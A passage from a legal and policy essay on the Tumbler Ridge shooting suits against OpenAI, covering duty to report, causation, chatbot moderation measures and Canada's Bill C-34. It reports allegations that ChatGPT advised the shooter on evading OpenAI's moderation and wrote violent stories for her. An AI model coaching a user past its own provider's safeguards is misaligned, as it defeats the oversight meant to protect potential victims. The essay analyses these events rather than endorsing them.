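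The plaintiffs must show that the law treats a chatbot as a product, that a safer design was feasible, and that the design contributed to the attack. OpenAI may also rely on the First Amendment, which the widow in the Florida litigation argues cannot shield its conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The closest precedent slightly favors her. In May 2025 a federal judge in Orlando allowed a mother's product claims over her son's suicide to proceed against Character.AI, another chatbot company, and declined to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output is protected speech.

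According to Bot Mutiny's report on the December motion, OpenAI answers the design claim by saying that ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI also says that after newer versions repeatedly refused her, she wrote that she would use another AI model, and her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90 percent.

The refusals help OpenAI answer the claim that ChatGPT encouraged her, if they came when they mattered, but they make it harder to argue that the company could not have seen the danger, at least if many of the refused prompts were about violence. A user whose requests are refused 1,800 times is very unusual. Employees may never have seen the total, but a company that can count the refusals for a court could have counted them for its reviewers. The user's remark about switching also shows a limit of refusing,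 because a dangerous person may move to a competitor whose reviewers know nothing about the old conversations. A report to the police would still have been about the same person, whichever chatbot she used.

The suits also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting a mass shooting. This claim is the least likely to succeed because it requires actual knowledge and intent. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by failing to remove the terrorists' supporters. *Taamneh* interpreted a federal statute, but a California judge would probably find its reasoning persuasive.

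### Would a report have prevented the shooting?

Even if OpenAI had a duty, the plaintiffs must show that the shooting would probably not have happened if the company had called the police. Each step that prevention depended on lowers that probability. To use invented figures, suppose there was an 80 percent chance that the RCMP would have followed up a referral in June 2025, a 60 percent chance that officers would then have removed guns or arranged treatment, and a 60 percent chance that this would have prevented an attack eight months later. The chance that a report would have prevented the shooting is then 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 29 percent. Reporting would have been well worth doing at those odds, but the families would lose because courts require more than 50 percent.

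The evidence may support higher numbers, because officers had taken guns from the home before and a report of violent conversations could have led them to do it again or to refuse to return them. It may also support lower ones. Georgia investigators visited Colt Gray's home 16 months before he attacked his school and closed the file, and the British Columbia shooter's online remarks might have seemed no more alarming. OpenAI says that much of the evidence on causation lies in British Columbia, with police, mental health workers and school officials whom a California court cannot compel to testify (MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026)). That is a fair reason to hold the trial in Canada, but OpenAI would also benefit if the trial concentrated on what the police and doctors did.

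Under European human rights law, a family suing a government could prove causation more easily. The European Court of Human Rights asks whether reasonable measures had a real prospect of changing the outcome, and Finland lost the Kauhajoki case without proof that taking the gun would have saved anyone. If negligence law used the same test, OpenAI's silence in June 2025 would be much harder to defend.

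### Whether liability rewards not looking

OpenAI argues in Florida that it could not have known what the gunman planned. It can't make quite the same argument in San Francisco, because its employees read the flagged conversations. Jeong calls this a paradox, because a provider that monitors conversations bears more responsibility than one that doesn't. A company could respond to the Tumbler Ridge suits by switching off its detection software or by letting software ban accounts without human review.

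The worry has a precedent in a 1995 ruling by a New York judge that the online service Prodigy could be liable as a publisher for a user's defamatory post, partly because it moderated its message boards. The next year, Congress responded by passing section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from most liability for what their users post and lets them remove offensive material without losing that protection. Section 230 probably wouldn't protect OpenAI here. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the appeals court that covers California held that the section did not bar a suit over a website's failure to warn a user about two rapists who were using the site to find victims, because the claim did not treat the site as a publisher.

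Some Washington clinicians reacted to *Volk* by asking patients fewer questions. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act could likewise discourage companies from looking for threats, because they must report only once they are aware of a possible threat, and another article bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor.

But a company that stops human review can still face design claims, which don't depend on what any employee saw. A jury could treat the removal of a working safety check as evidence of a defect. Press coverage, regulators and staff also discourage companies from ending review. Since the shooting, OpenAI has kept human review and widened its criteria for reporting users. A smaller company without such scrutiny might end review without anyone outside knowing.

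The rule on child sexual abuse material is similar. It requires companies to report what they find but not to search for it, and large companies search anyway. Federal law largely protects them from suits over those reports, a protection that a court deciding a negligence case can't offer in advance. But the court could base liability on what the company did with what it knew. A company would then have met its duty if a reviewer read the conversations, asked sensible questions and recorded the reasons for not reporting, even if that decision was wrong. It would have breached its duty if a manager overruled a reviewer who wanted to report because the manager feared bad publicity, as the plaintiffs allege and OpenAI denies.

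## Which responses fit a threat with no target

Whatever the court decides about OpenAI's duty to the people of Tumbler Ridge, a provider that finds a worrying conversation has many options short of calling the police. It can't warn an unknown victim, so it has to deal with the user or someone who can reach the user. The mildest responses stay within the conversation, unknown to anyone else, while the most intrusive is a police visit to the user's home.

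### Answers, questions and helplines

At a minimum, a provider can withhold information that would help someone kill. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could enable violence, and to answer neutral questions about violence without operational detail. These refusals protect whomever the user has in mind, even if the user names no one, and they inconvenience most users very little. But they hinder only attackers who lack information, and most of the active shooters in the FBI's study either owned a gun already or bought one legally.

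Asking the user what he means is slightly riskier, because he may feel accused. "Are you thinking of hurting someone?" gives an angry user a chance to take the remark back, and a frightened one a chance to admit that he has been looking at guns. He may also lie or close the window. The company should tell him before he answers that employees might read what he types, since otherwise it is collecting evidence from him while appearing to be concerned for him.

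ChatGPT also lists local crisis services for users in distress and encourages them to talk to a professional or someone they trust. After Tumbler Ridge, O'Leary promised helplines specific to the user's country or region. A helpline suits someone who is suicidal as well as violent. It is much less suited to a man who thinks his boss deserves to die and doesn't consider himself ill, but offering it to both takes almost no effort.

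OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* focuses on psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. A later update, described in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), also targets harm to others. A separate model now writes short "safety summaries" of earlier chats, which OpenAI keeps for a limited time and uses only in rare, serious cases. If a user wrote on Monday that he hated everyone at work and asks on Thursday when a building is busiest, ChatGPT can connect the two messages.

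OpenAI tested the update on conversations that imitated high-risk situations. Safe responses in harm-to-others cases improved by 16 percent when the danger emerged within one long chat and by 52 percent when it emerged across several chats. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, but the rate of safe responses cannot exceed 100 percent, so a 52 percent rise means that the rate across several chats was at most 66 percent before the update (1 ÷ 1.52). If OpenAI meant 52 percentage points, the rate was at most 48 percent. Either way, the older version gave the wrong response in at least a third of the tests that spanned several chats. The tests were deliberately hard, so it presumably did better in ordinary use.

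The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. They are good enough to use for making ChatGPT more careful, but a report to the police should be based on the messages themselves.

These tests measured what ChatGPT wrote. Finding out what users did afterwards is much harder, but there is some indirect evidence that talking to a chatbot can change people's minds. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This result may not apply to people planning revenge, because a grievance over a lost job is not a mistaken belief about facts, and they are unlike people who agree to a debate in a study.

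### What 1,800 refusals show

Bot Mutiny reports that, according to OpenAI's court filing, ChatGPT refused the Tumbler Ridge attacker's requests over 1,800 times and suggested she get professional help over 500 times. The plaintiffs describe a much more compliant chatbot. One complaint alleges that ChatGPT wrote violent stories for her, according to Global News' *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026). Plaintiffs also claim that updates in the fall of 2025 made violent content easier to get. OpenAI disputes this and accuses them of quoting the conversations selectively. Mother Jones found that ChatGPT had advised her on how to avoid OpenAI's moderation systems, according to Bot Mutiny.

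Both accounts could be true, because nobody has published the total number of prompts. If she sent 2,000, ChatGPT refused nearly all of them. If she sent 20,000, it refused about 9 percent and could have written many violent stories in response to the rest.

The figures also suggest that most refusals came without an offer of help. Even if every recommendation accompanied a refusal, only about 28 percent of the refusals would have included one. Repeating the advice 500 times was not enough to prevent the attack. This doesn't show that such advice is useless, since someone who took it and hurt nobody would never appear in a lawsuit.

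### Stricter answers and ended chats

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced stricter automatic measures that would start over the following weeks, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) describes in detail. ChatGPT will give less information about past mass attacks and the people who committed them, even when other websites have it. It will not reconstruct an attack, explain how the attacker got the weapons, or compare in detail how much harm different attacks did. These limits apply to everyone, whatever their age or reason for asking. Users can still ask how an attack affected victims and communities and how to spot warning signs, Constantin reports.

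This measure addresses a real warning sign, because people moving towards an attack sometimes study earlier attackers as models. It also doesn't depend on a target. But a determined user can find the same facts with a search engine, and the rule also restricts historians, journalists and threat assessors. I expect the ban on detailed comparisons of harm to do more good than the ban on facts, since someone who wants to outdo an earlier killer is looking for a ranking.

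ChatGPT will also answer more cautiously when a user's recent chats show signs of possible violence. OpenAI is working on applying the same caution to anyone it predicts is under 18, even if nothing in their chats suggests violence. It is also working on limiting what teenagers can learn from ChatGPT about weapons and security systems. The company has not defined the warning signs or said how often its software mistakes an adult for a teenager. Adults can correct that mistake by proving their age to an outside company.

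The most significant change is that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation by itself when the user seems fixated on violence or on badly hurting someone. If this happens several times, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. Neither step requires the user to have stated an intention or chosen a victim, so they cover cases that most legal rules omit.

Ending the chat is much milder than a ban and stops the software from feeding an obsession, but it also removes the chance to ask what the user means. A lonely man who has talked about massacres every night for a month may have told nobody else. Ending the chat could make him reconsider, or it could convince him that nobody will listen. It would be better to ask what the user means, offer help, and end the chat only if the user keeps returning to the subject. Whether a human reviewer then sees the ended chat matters more than ending it.

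### What a ban leaves behind

Human review intrudes on the user more than any automatic measure, because a stranger reads what he thought was private. OpenAI limits its reviewers' access and binds them to confidentiality. Review is the only response on this list that can correct the software's mistakes before someone outside the company hears about them.

Reviewers at OpenAI can then ban the user, and the company says it aims to do so immediately once it finds a bannable offense. It may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal, which gives the reviewer the user's own explanation, missing until then.

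A ban does little to protect an unknown victim unless the user needed that account to carry out an attack or was becoming more dangerous by using it. Suppose Mark, the invented warehouse worker, had talked to a chatbot about shootings and the company had banned him for it in April. In May he buys a rifle, and in June he gives away his dog. A reviewer might have seen both if the account had stayed open. After the ban, he can open another account, switch to a competitor that knows nothing about him, or run a free, unmonitored model on his own computer. The company no longer knows what he is doing, and nobody else has heard about him.

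This is roughly what happened after OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker, who continued on a second account. Geist (2026) opposes a duty to report, but writes in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that, in hindsight, reporting would have done more good than the ban.

Research on social media gives mixed evidence about exclusion, which can reduce a group's total activity while making the members who remain active more hostile. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro et al., 2021) followed two communities that moved to their own websites after Reddit restricted them. Both became smaller and less active. In one of them, a forum for Donald Trump's supporters, the members who moved showed more signs of hostility and radicalization than before. These groups posted in public, so the findings transfer poorly to one person typing alone.

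A company can still reasonably ban someone who is using its product to rehearse a massacre, and a ban may jolt a user who hadn't realized how he sounded. The company could instead keep the account open for a few weeks, with strict limits on the AI's answers, while reviewers decide what to do. This would let reviewers see whether the user is getting worse, but they would be quietly watching someone who thinks he is talking only to a machine. If the police asked the company to do this, it would also raise constitutional problems in the United States, because courts can treat a private company that searches on the government's behalf as part of the government.

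Whichever response the company chooses, it should decide before banning the user whether to tell anyone, and it should keep the conversations. Canada's proposed online safety law, *Bill C-34*, would require social media services to preserve for a year any content inciting violence that they take down. A chatbot company that bans someone over violence has the same reason to keep the conversations.

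### People who can reach the user

When the user is a teenager, the obvious person to tell is a parent. OpenAI's *Esittelyssä käytönvalvonta* (2025), the Finnish edition of its announcement of parental controls, describes the alerts as they worked at launch. If the software detects that a teenager may be thinking of self-harm, a small trained team reviews the case and, if it finds acute distress, contacts the parents by email, text message and phone notification. OpenAI accepted that some alerts would be false but said it was better to alert a parent than stay silent. Parents can opt out of the alerts, and they don't see the conversations.

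In July 2026 OpenAI extended the alerts to parents whose child it bans for violent activity. It said the alerts were not meant for fiction, gaming, discussion of news or politics, general anger, or abstract questions. OpenAI's sample message says only that the company has deactivated the account under its policy on acts of violence, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*. Moonshot, a firm that works against online violence, helped design the feature. Its founder, Vidhya Ramalingam, called it "one of many measures that will be needed".

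Notifying a parent fills part of the gap that a ban leaves. A parent can lock up a gun, question the child and call a doctor without knowing who the target is. But the parent learns about the danger only after OpenAI has closed the account, and may assume that a message about a policy violation refers to something minor, such as swearing. The message should at least advise the parent to check whether the child can get hold of a weapon.

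The alert also requires the teenager's account to be linked to a parent's. Semafor points out that teenagers have little incentive to give their real age and connect a parent, and those with something to hide have the least. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky welcome separate protections for minors but want evidence that they work. Useful evidence would include how many parents opened the alert, how many then locked up a gun, and how many alerts the parents considered mistaken.

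Some parents will do nothing when alerted. Colt Gray's father knew that police had asked about a school shooting threat and still bought his son a rifle, and the Southport attacker's parents knew in the final week that he had weapons. A parent may also be the person the teenager wants to kill. An alert would warn that parent but could also start a violent argument, so a reviewer has to look for signs that a parent is the target before sending one.

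OpenAI said in April that it would soon let adult users choose a trusted contact to notify when the user may need support. Someone planning a massacre has little reason to choose one, or may choose a friend who admires the plan. A user who signed up during a calmer period would benefit most. Mark's sister would be an excellent choice.

A crisis service or threat assessment team is better equipped than a relative because its members can interview the user and arrange treatment, but it can be hard to find one. Most American public schools have a team, but the provider often doesn't know which school a user attends, and adults may live where no team exists. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, its emergency exception would let a provider send a user's messages to a public school district, but the provider would need the user's consent to send them to a private helpline. A provider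 also can't control what a school does with the information. In a state that requires expulsion for threats, a call meant to get a 15-year-old counseling could lead to his expulsion.

When only the police can act, the provider can still limit what it sends them. A useful referral contains the user's name and location, the passages about violence, the chatbot's replies to them, and the reasons for concern. Months of talk about depression or a marriage can stay out unless they bear on the danger, much as the judges in *Smith v. Jones* released only part of the psychiatrist's affidavit. The referral should also list what the company doesn't know, such as the target, the date, and whether the user has a gun. Officers are less likely to arrive expecting a gunman if the referral tells them the user has not mentioned a weapon.

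### Five messages

How these responses fit together depends on the message. Consider five invented users:

- A man who has complained about noise for weeks writes, "I'm going to kill my neighbor."
- A 17-year-old writes, "I'm going to shoot up a school."
- A user spends four days asking for scenes of shootings and never says he wants to carry one out.
- A novelist who has been discussing her plot for months asks for a chapter narrated by a gunman.
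- A woman whose husband has just left her writes at three in the morning, "I want everyone dead."

The table treats each rule as if it applied to a chatbot company, although only OpenAI's own criteria do.

| Message | Identifiable-victim rule | Foreseeable-victim rule | School decision tree | OpenAI, August 2025 | OpenAI, 2026 | Response that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "My neighbor" | Probably a duty | Duty | Very serious, unless he explains it | Police only if imminent | Police possible without a date | Ask; urgent review; police if he doesn't retract it |
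| "A school", user of 17 | Doubtful | Duty | Very serious, unless he explains it | Police only if imminent | Police possible without a date | Ask; urgent review; parent, then police if still unresolved |
| Four days of shooting scenes | No duty | Duty only if other signs show danger | Interview; no threat yet | Ban, no police | Police possible | Stricter answers; ask; review the whole account |
| Novelist's chapter | No duty | No duty | No threat | Nothing | Nothing | Write it without usable detail |
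| "I want everyone dead" | No duty | Depends on what she says next | Transient if she explains it | Nothing | Police only with further signs | Ask; crisis help; review if she has a plan or a gun |

The neighbor is the only potential victim in the table whom someone could probably warn. The company should leave the warning to the police, who can find out who lives next door and whether officers have been called there before. If the man lives in a building of 40 apartments, the police may be as unsure whom he meant as the hospital staff were in *Maas*, but they can go and ask him.

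The school decision tree works less well for a chatbot provider assessing the 17-year-old. Under Cornell's method, a team that can't tell whether a threat is serious treats it as substantive, which is sensible when the team can question the student in person. A chatbot user may fail to answer only because he has gone to bed, and a provider that treated every unanswered question as a substantive threat would report an enormous number of jokes to the police. The provider has to look at his other messages instead. If he has mentioned a date, a gun or being humiliated by classmates, the reviewer should try to reach a parent the same day, and should call the police if no parent responds or the danger looks urgent. If he has spent the evening on chemistry homework and made one remark about the test, a note on the account is enough.

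The user with four days of shooting scenes resembles both the Tumbler Ridge attacker as OpenAI first saw her and the novelist, and the word "story" doesn't distinguish the two. A novelist usually has characters, revisions and an interest in what happens to the survivors. A reviewer should worry more if the gunman in the scenes shares the user's name or school, if the user asks about real buildings and weapon prices, or if he admires actual killers. Without such signs, four days of scenes justify attention but not a police visit. The October measures could affect both this user and the novelist, since software may classify a chat about a fictional massacre as fixation, and the novelist may need a person to restore her access.

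The woman whose husband has left is probably in more danger than anyone around her. ChatGPT should ask directly whether she is thinking of killing herself or anyone else and whether there is a gun in the house. Under its August 2025 policy, OpenAI would not have called the police if reviewers classed her case as self-harm, even if she had a gun. If she says that she means it and that his pistol is in the drawer, the distinction between suicide and violence toward others no longer matters much, because one visit could address both.

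### The argument over a lower threshold

David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, has pressed hardest for a legal reporting standard. He wants a "clear and transparent threshold" that would protect Canadians and also protect companies from privacy complaints, because they would be following the law, paNOW reports. Other companies would have to meet the same standard as OpenAI, so a dangerous user could not avoid reporting by switching chatbots. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, told the Lethbridge Herald (2026) that a reporting rule should be on the table but warned against treating it as easy. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), in a University of Minnesota law journal, argues for a legal framework on the ground that OpenAI's silence broke no Canadian law and would have broken no American one.

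Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, thinks lowering the standard would be a mistake because users could face police investigations, or worse, over things they wrote privately. He also expects a rule requiring chatbot companies to report worrying words to spread to text messages, emails and documents stored online, since the same logic applies to them. It would then reach almost everything people write. He would judge OpenAI on whether it had sound procedures and followed them, and would first require companies to publish their standards and yearly counts of reports. If the standards then looked too strict, the government could set uniform ones.

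Eby's supporters can answer that a law could cover only services whose staff already review conversations. That limit is hard to maintain because companies now build chatbots into email and word processors, which strengthens Geist's worry. His preference for judging the process is less convincing, because reviewers can follow a bad rule perfectly, as they may have done in June 2025.

Geist and Eby disagree less than they seem to, since both want a uniform public standard and Eby has not said how low it should be. Philippe Dufresne, Canada's privacy commissioner, also supports protection from imminent harm if it respects privacy and includes "appropriate thresholds", according to Global News.

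Bill C-34, which the government introduced in June 2026, is closer to Geist's approach. It sets no threshold for calling the police. Social media services would have to disclose the criteria, "if any", that they use to decide whether to notify the police when there are "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. They would also report how many notifications they made and to which agencies. The published version would leave out the circumstances of each case. Services could not tell a user that they had reported him, which avoids the problem with Canada's existing emergency exception, which requires the company to write to the user.

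The bill goes further for chatbots. According to Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, who criticized the bill in the Epoch Times, section 51 would make companies immediately interrupt any chat in which a user expresses an intention to commit an act that could kill or seriously injure someone. They would also have to refer the user to an appropriate crisis service and, under section 58, disclose their criteria for contacting the RCMP. Neilson objects that companies would have to monitor everything to find these chats, and that people would stop discussing extremism, crime or their own mental health. He thinks fines of up to 3 percent of global revenue would push companies to send false alarms to the police, who would then read private messages without the judicial authorization they would normally need.

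His point about incentives is good. A company that risks a fine for missing a dangerous conversation, and nothing for an unnecessary referral, will refer too many people. Parliament could reduce that pressure by protecting companies that make and record a reasonable decision, including a decision not to report. His point about warrants is less convincing as an objection to narrow referrals, because officers who receive a few passages would still normally need authorization to search the rest of the account. The bill's duty applies only once a user expresses an intention to act, so it would miss a user who asks for shooting scenes and never says he wants to act.

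Others want to fix the bill rather than stop it. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the nonprofit Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step whose effect depends on the details, according to paNOW's *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). Schuler's *OpenMedia to CHPC* reports that in November 2026, with the bill still in committee, the digital rights group OpenMedia asked for a more independent regulator and for safety plans that protect users' rights.

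Neither side has addressed the most important number, the share of the *additional* people caught by a lower threshold who would attack. Suppose reviewers are very worried about 20 users, of whom 1 in 10 would attack, and moderately worried about another 80, of whom 1 in 100 would. Reporting only the first group reaches 2 attackers. Reporting everyone reaches 2.8 attackers among 100 people, or 1 in 36, which passes the invented 1-in-40 test for a police visit. But the additional 80 people, at 1 in 100, fall well short of that test. A company could therefore lower its threshold and still publish a respectable overall success rate while most of the new visits were unjustified. A direct question, a closer review or a call to a parent would suit those 80 people better. To find out which side is right, regulators would need referral results grouped by how worried the reviewers were, which the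 counts required by Bill C-34 would not provide.
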